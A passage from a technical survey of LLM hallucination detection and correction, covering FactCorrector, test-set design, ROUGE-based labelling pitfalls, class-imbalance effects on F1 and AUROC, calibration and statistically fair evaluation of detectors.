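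Two other methods work while the model is still writing. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) learns a measure of uncertainty for the partial graph as a whole and uses it to control which steps the model adds. As with the other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the learned measure is inaccurate.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) checks each step of a scientific argument against physical laws and the steps already accepted. If a step fails, the model goes back to the accepted steps and tries another continuation. The paper reports 91.7% scientific validity at a target of 90% on PhyX, a set of physics problems, but only 50.1% of the final answers were correct. DeepSeek-R1 reached 49.8% without these checks, so the checks hardly helped the model solve more problems. The paper also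 gives two accuracies for GPT-4 on the same test, 43.5% and 45.8%, a larger gap than the one between its method and DeepSeek-R1.

### Correcting claims with FactCorrector

Deletion can't supply the right birth year. FactCorrector, the system by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, tries to do so by combining FactReasoner's posteriors with the evidence behind them:

1. FactReasoner splits the response into claims, retrieves passages and computes each claim's posterior.
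2. The program lists the false claims together with every passage linked to them, whether it supports or contradicts them. It also lists the unverified claims.
3. A language model rewrites the response, correcting the false claims and leaving out the unverified ones.
4. FactReasoner scores the new version. If its factual precision is higher, the program keeps it and starts again. Otherwise it returns the previous version.

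The loop also stops when precision reaches a chosen target. RAC, an older method, corrects each claim using only the passages retrieved for that claim. In FactCorrector, a passage retrieved for the claim about Varga's prize can also help correct her birth year.

The researchers built Veli5 to test FactCorrector, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of its 17,522 entries use the answer with the most votes, and the other half use a deliberately false answer written by Mixtral 8x22B. FactCorrector itself produced the reference corrections.

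The table gives average factual precision on 200 test questions. In the "own knowledge" column, a language model corrected the response without retrieved evidence or a graph.

| Language model | Before | Own knowledge | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
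| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On Veli5, FactCorrector raised precision by 0.21 on average, and correction from the model's own knowledge raised it by 0.17. For three of the four models, the two gains were within 0.02 of each other. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit content in training, which would make Veli5 an easy test for a method that uses no evidence. On biographies, correction from the model's own knowledge did worse than FactCorrector with all four models and lowered precision with two of them.

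All these numbers come from FactReasoner, the same assessor that guided FactCorrector's corrections, running on the same language model. FactCorrector also keeps a new version only if FactReasoner gives it a higher score. The competing methods didn't have this advantage. If the relation model wrongly labels a true claim as contradicted, FactCorrector will change the claim, FactReasoner will no longer find the contradiction, and precision will rise even though the text has become worse. Part of the 0.21 may therefore reflect better agreement with FactReasoner instead of better facts.

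Another experiment shows that such damage occurs. The researchers gave the system 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting evidence, so the right response was to change nothing. DeepSeek-3.2 judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. With Llama, FactCorrector preserved 60% of the claims and RAC preserved 77%. With Granite, FactCorrector preserved 78% and RAC preserved 73%. With Mixtral, both preserved 87%.

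The human study gives a more independent measure, though it covered only 30 corrections. On average, each original answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones:

| False claims | | True claims | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not corrected enough | 26.4% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Overcorrected or invalid | 6.2% | Partly preserved or invalid | 11.4% |

If these percentages apply to all the claims together, FactCorrector fixed about 47 false claims and lost about 37 true ones. Factual precision does not reflect this loss, because it is calculated only from the claims in the new text. A user who wants a short, reliable answer may accept losing some true claims, but someone editing a detailed article probably would not.

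Each round of correction also repeats FactReasoner's comparisons between claims and passages. To avoid this repetition, the researchers trained a smaller model on Veli5 to correct a response in a single call. This model improved precision on the test questions with all four assessors, though less than FactCorrector did. Its training examples are FactCorrector's corrections, so it has probably also learned to drop true claims.

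## How detectors are tested

Researchers test a detector by running it on text that someone has already labelled as supported or unsupported, then comparing its scores with the labels. The result depends on the labels and the mix of claims as well as on the detector, so the same method can do very well on one test set and very badly on another.

### What goes into a test set

Building a test set requires choosing whose text to use, which unit to label, what reference to check it against and who labels it. The table compares five sets from earlier sections with a newer one, FactScore-STEM-Geo, which covers science and geography.

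| Test set | Text written by | Unit labelled | Reference | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio-GPT3 | GPT-3 | sentence | Wikipedia | people |
| FELM | ChatGPT | segment of an answer | web sources | people |
| FactCheckGPT | ChatGPT | sentence with one fact | web sources | people |
| FActScore biographies | ChatGPT | claim | Wikipedia | people |
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | words within an answer | the supplied source text | people |
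| FactScore-STEM-Geo | any model the tester chooses | claim or sentence | the subject's Wikipedia article | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The five older sets contain text from long-superseded models, and their human labels apply only to that text. Testing a detector on a new model's errors therefore requires new labels. The prompts are easier to reuse. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard and colleagues gave 500 FActScore prompts to five newer models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the biographies. A result "on FActScore" can thus refer to old text with human labels or to newer text with a model's labels.

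The same team built FactScore-STEM-Geo from the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each of four categories, such as chemical elements. The grader checks a claim only against its subject's article, so a true claim that the article omits counts as false. Choosing subjects with long articles makes this less common but limits the test to well-documented subjects. The best AUROC on this set was between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the model that wrote the text.

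Test results can differ greatly depending on whether claims or sentences are scored. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were, because one error makes a whole sentence wrong. The best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences.

The source of the text also matters for some detectors. A detector that compares claims with evidence works the same way regardless of who wrote them. Self-consistency, however, measures whether a model repeats its own claims, so it is less meaningful when one model writes the text and another supplies the extra answers. Hou and colleagues tested BTProp mainly on text from other models, and separately on text that the checking model had written.

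### Labels based on word overlap

Test sets of short questions usually include reference answers. Many researchers label a model's answer automatically by comparing its words with the reference. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, computes the share of each text that this series covers, and combines the two shares into an F1 score. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

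Suppose the question is where the fictional chemist Elena Varga was born and the reference is "Szeged". The correct answer "Elena Varga was born in the city of Szeged" scores 0.2 because only one of its nine words matches, so it counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "She was born in 1920", the answer "She was born in 1921" scores 0.8 and counts as correct.

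In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much such labels distort the results. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets, then labelled each answer once with ROUGE and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives each detector's average AUROC. Perplexity and the two entropies measure the model's uncertainty about its words or answers, and the last three detectors use its internal activity.

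| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

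Which detector performs best depends on the labels. With ROUGE labels, eRank comes first for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but semantic entropy comes first for both with the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE to the judge's labels lowers the scores of all six detectors on Mistral's answers, but on Llama's answers it raises the scores of three, by varying amounts.

Janiak and colleagues' headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real Google queries. They divide the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over random guessing.

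Answer length explains much of this. ROUGE gives long answers low scores, so any detector that responds to length will seem to detect hallucinations. An earlier version of *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which leaves the content unchanged. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

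Length is also a real clue to whether an answer is wrong, because wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge labeled them. A new detector should therefore at least outperform answer length. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, better than Eigenscore (0.694) but worse than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, average length did worse than both methods.

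To check the labels, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't give the error rates for ordinary answers. Over all the answers, ROUGE scores separated answers the judge marked correct from those it marked incorrect with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. The other four automatic measures tested, including BERTScore, which compares word vectors, did worse, so replacing ROUGE with one of them would make the labels worse.

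### Labels from people and from models

People disagree about labels too. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In Janiak and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.80. The correction for chance matters most when false claims are rare. If two annotators each label 5% of claims as false, they would agree on 90.5% of all claims by chance, so even 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.58.

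In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) avoided most of the labelling by having GPT-4o write both supported and unsupported claims about long documents. Three annotators checked 540 of these claims and agreed with 97% to 99% of the intended labels. The check was lenient because the annotators could already see the label they were judging, and all the claims came from documents cut to about 4,000 tokens. Even correctly labelled errors may be unrealistic, and Sinha found that a detector can be perfect on artificial errors but useless on natural-looking ones.

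A model can label thousands of claims cheaply, but it may make the same errors as the model that wrote them. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash split responses into claims and graded them, including claims from its own responses. It checked the claims against a Wikipedia article, which is safer than grading from memory. FactCorrector's main test is riskier because the same assessor guided the corrections and then graded them.

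Even random labelling errors distort a detector's measured performance more as models improve. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of claims in each direction, and a perfect detector gives every false claim a higher suspicion score than every true one. If 40% of claims are false, the detector's measured AUROC is 0.95. If 5% are false, half of the claims labelled false are actually true, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.75. Labels accurate enough for testing detectors on ChatGPT's old biographies may therefore be too noisy for testing them on a model that rarely makes mistakes.

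### Answers that leak into the test

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's internal activity or repeated answers. They report that four of their six test sets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by comparing wording, without measuring what the model knows.

One control computes a simple similarity between the wording of the false answer and that of the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. On the other two sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, its AUROC was near 0.50. The control uses the reference answer, so nobody could deploy it as a detector. The printed formula also gives both answers in a pair the same score, so the program must have computed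 something slightly different. Even so, the control's results make high scores on the first four sets weak evidence that a detector works.

On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, including SAPLMA (2023), reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while the methods that need no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The RAGTruth result is less conclusive than it sounds. Hussain and Kantarcioglu held out a fifth of their 500 responses for testing, about 31 in one class and 69 in the other. With so few responses, the AUROC of a useless detector varies by about ±0.12 by chance, so the test could easily miss a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60. They also ran the full set of methods with only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which did not write RAGTruth's labelled answers. Llama's internal activity may contain little trace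 of another model's uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence about detectors that compare claims with the source text.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that the leading detectors did no better than simple linear classifiers after the researchers controlled for a confounding effect. On new kinds of data, all of them performed close to chance.

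Researchers are now building broader tests. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of metrics on text from 37 language models. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for a good test set and a new test set for answers based on retrieved text.

### Rare and common errors

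Suppose that a detector flags 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many claims are false. For 1,000 claims:

| | 40% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 320 of 400 | 40 of 50 |
| True claims flagged | 60 of 600 | 95 of 950 |
| Flags that are right | 320 of 380 (84%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.895 |

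In the second case, seven out of ten flagged claims are true. The detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of true claims to bring precision back to 84%. Accuracy is higher in the second case even though precision is lower, and a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.95. AUROC would be the same in both cases, so it does not reflect the drop in precision.

Published test sets differ at least this much in their share of unsupported claims. Elaraby and Maheswari use three. Their own has 2,000 unsupported claims and 500 supported ones. FinDVer, whose claims are about financial reports, has 350 of each. The long-document part of UniSummEval has 402 unsupported summary sentences and 4,897 supported ones. The detector above would be right about 97% of the claims it flags in the first set, 89% in the second and 40% in the third. UniSummEval's sentences come from real summaries,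 so its proportions are probably the closest to what a user would see.

High F1 scores can be equally misleading when the target class is common, as with CalamrFlow on HDM-Bench. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) checks answers that a language model picks from a knowledge graph. On two of its three test sets, about 72% of the answers are wrong, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 83.5. Its detector, a graph neural network, reached 87.4 and 84.3, which looks like almost no improvement. AUPRC shows the difference much better, at 72 for flagging everything and 94 and 90 for the network.

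On the third set, where half of the answers are wrong, 85% of GPT-5-mini's flags were correct, but it found only 45% of the wrong answers. Its F1 was 59.2, lower than the 65.9 from flagging every answer, although its flags would be far more useful.

The same check changes how to read two results from earlier sections. About 73% of the sentences in WikiBio-GPT3 are inaccurate, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of about 84. Hou and colleagues report F1 scores between 84.3 and 87.6 on that set, across all methods and both models. They chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test data, so no method could do worse than flagging everything. Marinescu and colleagues measure how well methods find supported claims, which make up 62% of the claims in the 157 ChatGPT biographies they used. Accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.77. With Wikipedia passages, none of the three prompts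 that judge claims one at a time reached that level.

### Errors that cancel out

Some papers measure how well a detector estimates a response's factual precision, the fraction of its claims that are true. Wrong verdicts can cancel out in this measure. Suppose a response has six true claims and four false ones, and a detector rejects three of the true claims and accepts three of the false ones. It accepts six claims in total, so its estimate of 0.6 is correct, although six of its ten verdicts are wrong.

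A detector can estimate the share of supported claims accurately while misjudging many individual claims. With Llama 3.1 70B and Wikipedia passages, the FActScore prompt labeled 19 claims in the average biography as supported, and human annotators labeled 20 of 31 as supported. The prompt's F1 of 0.73 implies that only about 14 of its 19 were right, so it accepted about five unsupported claims and rejected about six supported ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, and averaging over biographies cancels more of them. The prompt's mean estimate of factual precision was 0.59, close to the true 0.62, but its average error for a single biography was 0.16. An accurate mean may be enough for comparing language models, but a user who wants to know which claims to delete needs correct verdicts on individual claims.

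AUROC has a related weakness when researchers pool claims from many responses. Suppose two biographies contain ten claims each. In one, nine claims are true, and a detector gives all ten a score of 0.9. In the other, three are true, and it gives all ten a score of 0.3. The detector can't distinguish true claims from false ones within either biography, but its pooled AUROC is 0.81 because it gives higher scores to the more accurate biography.

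Real detector scores contain a good deal of information about a response's overall accuracy. In the biographies Bouchard and colleagues tested, a response's average entailment score had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with its share of correct claims, depending on the model. Computing AUROC within each response and then averaging would show how well a detector separates correct from incorrect claims about the same subject. This average is more relevant than a pooled AUROC for methods that remove individual claims.

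### Calibration, Brier score and the share of claims kept

A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. The next table compares two detectors on 100 claims, 60 of which are true. Detector B splits the claims into two groups of 50.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.6 for every claim | 0.9 for 50 claims (40 true), 0.3 for 50 claims (20 true) |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
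| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Only B can separate true claims from false ones, but A has the better calibration error. The Brier score favours B. If all the claims in a group have the same score, it equals

$$\bar y(1-\bar y)+\sum_g w_g(s_g-y_g)^2-\sum_g w_g(y_g-\bar y)^2$$

where $\bar y$ is the overall share of true claims, and group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of the claims, with score $s_g$ and a share $y_g$ of true claims. The first term depends only on the test set, the second measures poor calibration, and the third measures separation. For B, the sum is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.21.

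Brier scores from different test sets aren't comparable because they depend on the share of claims that are true. If 95% of claims are true, giving every claim a score of 0.95 produces a Brier score below 0.05, which looks very good.

Like a conformal guarantee, calibration error is an average, so it can be low even when a detector is poorly calibrated on one group of claims. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to 100 claims about famous people, all true, and to 100 claims about obscure people, of which 80 are true. Its calibration error is zero because 90% of the 200 claims are true.

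The most direct test of filtering plots risk, the share of remaining claims that are false, against the share of claims kept. The program removes the most suspect claims first, and researchers recompute the risk after each removal. In the six-claim example from the first section, the risk starts at 2/6, falls to 1/5, rises to 1/4 when the program removes a true claim, and reaches zero with three claims left. Random deletion would leave it at 1/3 on average, and a perfect detector would bring it to zero with four claims left. Even when the curve looks good, researchers need to check which claims remain, because a detector can lower the risk by keeping only trivial statements such as "Szeged is a place". The part of the curve where few claims are left also depends on very little data.

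### A fair test of a graph method

A graph method usually differs in several ways from the methods it is compared with. It may use more evidence, more model calls and a different relation model, and any of these could explain a higher score. Marinescu and colleagues removed two common sources of bias by giving every method the same claims and stored passages, although only their graph pooled the passages.

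The methods also differed in how many model calls they made. For a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim, the pooled graph can use up to 93 calls per claim, while the simple prompts use one. With the same number of calls, a simple method could judge the claim against each passage separately, or repeat the judgement many times and average the results. When methods use models of different sizes, total computation is a better measure than the number of calls.

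A clearer test would change one thing at a time, with the same relation model throughout:

| Version | What an improvement over the previous row would measure |
|---|---|
| Each claim with its own passages, strongest entailment minus strongest contradiction | (starting point) |
| The same rule with all passages pooled | more evidence |
| Pooled passages, with a posterior for each claim computed separately | combining probabilities |
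| The whole graph, with joint inference | links between claims through shared passages |
| The whole graph, with links between passages as well | conflicts and agreement among the sources |

The last two rows isolate joint inference, and no experiment in the earlier sections runs the full series.

Researchers can also test a detector by shuffling the links, which means reattaching them to randomly chosen claims in the same response while keeping their number and probabilities the same. If the detector does nearly as well afterwards, it was mostly using the overall amount of support for the response, not the support for each claim. Moving links between responses removes that overall information too. If the detector is a trained network, researchers should retrain it on the shuffled graphs before testing.

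In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn and colleagues compared their graph network with a text classifier, RoBERTa, which was given the same labels and the same graph written out as a flat list of facts. The graph network had a higher F1 on two test sets (82.0 against 63.7, and 84.3 against 76.7) and about the same F1 on the third (87.4 against 87.7). RoBERTa's 63.7 is lower than the score for flagging everything, so it had learned little on that set, and beating it there is weak evidence that the graph's links help. The two systems also differ in much more than the links, so the same network without links would be a better control.

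Researchers should choose thresholds and other settings on separate data, and claims from one response should never appear on both sides of the split. Sawczyn and colleagues follow this rule by keeping all the answers to a question together. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed the settings of their classifiers before they opened the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench. They also shuffled the labels 30 times to see what score a detector would get by chance. With 30 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03, which is too coarse for a study that compares 22 detectors on six test sets.

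The margin of error has to account for claims in the same response being related. The 157 biographies contain about 4,900 claims. If a detector is right on 80% of them and the claims were independent, the 95% margin would be about ±1.1 points. But a detector that misreads one claim about a person is more likely to misread the next. If the correlation between its errors within a biography is 0.2, the formula for overlapping reports from the section on evidence applies here too:

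$$\frac{31}{1+30\times0.2}\approx4.4$$

Each biography then counts as about 4.4 independent claims, and the margin of error grows to about ±3 points. Graph methods probably increase the correlation, because one misread passage can shift the posteriors of many claims.

The practical solution is to resample whole responses. A program draws 157 biographies at random, allowing repeats, computes the difference in performance between two detectors on all the claims in those biographies, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the differences gives the margin of error. The standard deviations that Sawczyn and colleagues report over three training runs measure only how much the result varies from one run to the next.

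Any additional labels should go to new responses. With the same correlation of 0.2, doubling the number of claims in each biography to 62 would make each biography equivalent to 4.7 independent claims instead of 4.4, while doubling the number of biographies would double the equivalent number of independent claims in the whole test set.
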